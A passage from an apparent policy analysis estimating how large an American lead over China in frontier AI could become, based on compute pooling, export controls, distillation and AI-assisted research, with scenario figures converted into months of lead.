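China could also shrink the American lead by concentrating its compute, because a country's best model depends on how much compute one project can use, not on the national total. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In its scenario, China pools two-thirds of its compute, or 10 per cent of the world's, in one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent. The fivefold national advantage then shrinks to 1.5 to 2 times between the largest projects, which is a lead of two to three months under the formula. The scenario itself has China trailing by three to six months through 2028.

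Newer figures give a similar result. If China has 10 per cent of the world's compute and pools two-thirds of that in one project, the project would have almost 7 per cent. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, about 1.5 to 2.2 times as much as the Chinese project would have.

The AI Futures Project regards pooling as an assumption in China's favour. China would have to pool almost all its compute within a year or two while American companies stayed separate. Pooling would also take chips away from paying customers, and engineers would have to combine Nvidia and Huawei chips spread over many data centres. The scenario has pooling begin in 2026, but Chinese companies still release competing models. The United States could pool its compute too. Its five leading developers together used about 38 per cent of the world's operating compute, almost six times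 what the Chinese project would have.

### What a lead of 12 to 24 months would require

Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 policy paper that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. In this scenario, the United States and its allies would have to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese access to rented compute abroad, tighten controls on chip-making equipment and curb distillation. Chinese chipmakers would also have to remain years behind. In Anthropic's other scenario, governments take none of these steps and Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones.

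By the formula, a 12-month lead from compute alone requires a compute ratio of about 13, and a 24-month lead requires about 170. Anthropic cites a study that projects a ratio of about 11 if the United States tightens its restrictions, which would give a lead of about 11 months. Tighter restrictions and a complete end to distillation would therefore bring the lead close to the bottom of Anthropic's range, but still far below the top.

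The ratio could rise further if China had to rely on its own chips. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's home-grown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, and includes both smuggled chips and distillation in the second group. 80,000 Hours says that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China and that American chips will still provide about two-thirds of China's compute at the end of 2027. A ratio of 50 would give a lead of about 18 months. Even Huawei's past output overstates what China can make alone, because it relied on dies from TSMC that RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s. Chips already in China will keep working for years, so the ratio of total compute would approach 50 to 1 only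 slowly.

AI-assisted research could add to the lead. A company with more compute can run more copies of its best model as researchers, and those copies can help build a better model. Epoch AI thinks the gains so far are "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but it expects them to grow within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

Suppose American developers start with seven times as much effective compute as Chinese developers, and using AI in research raises American growth from 13-fold to 20-fold a year while Chinese growth stays at 13-fold. After two years the ratio would be almost 17, and the lead would have grown from about nine months to 11. The lead in months grows slowly because the leader also makes more progress each month. It would grow faster if each new model sped up research more than the last.

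Chinese developers can also use AI for research. MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training, and Anthropic warns that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their work. An American lead built on AI-assisted research would therefore depend on American companies preventing Chinese developers from using their best research models, or on having so much more compute to run them that equal access wouldn't matter.
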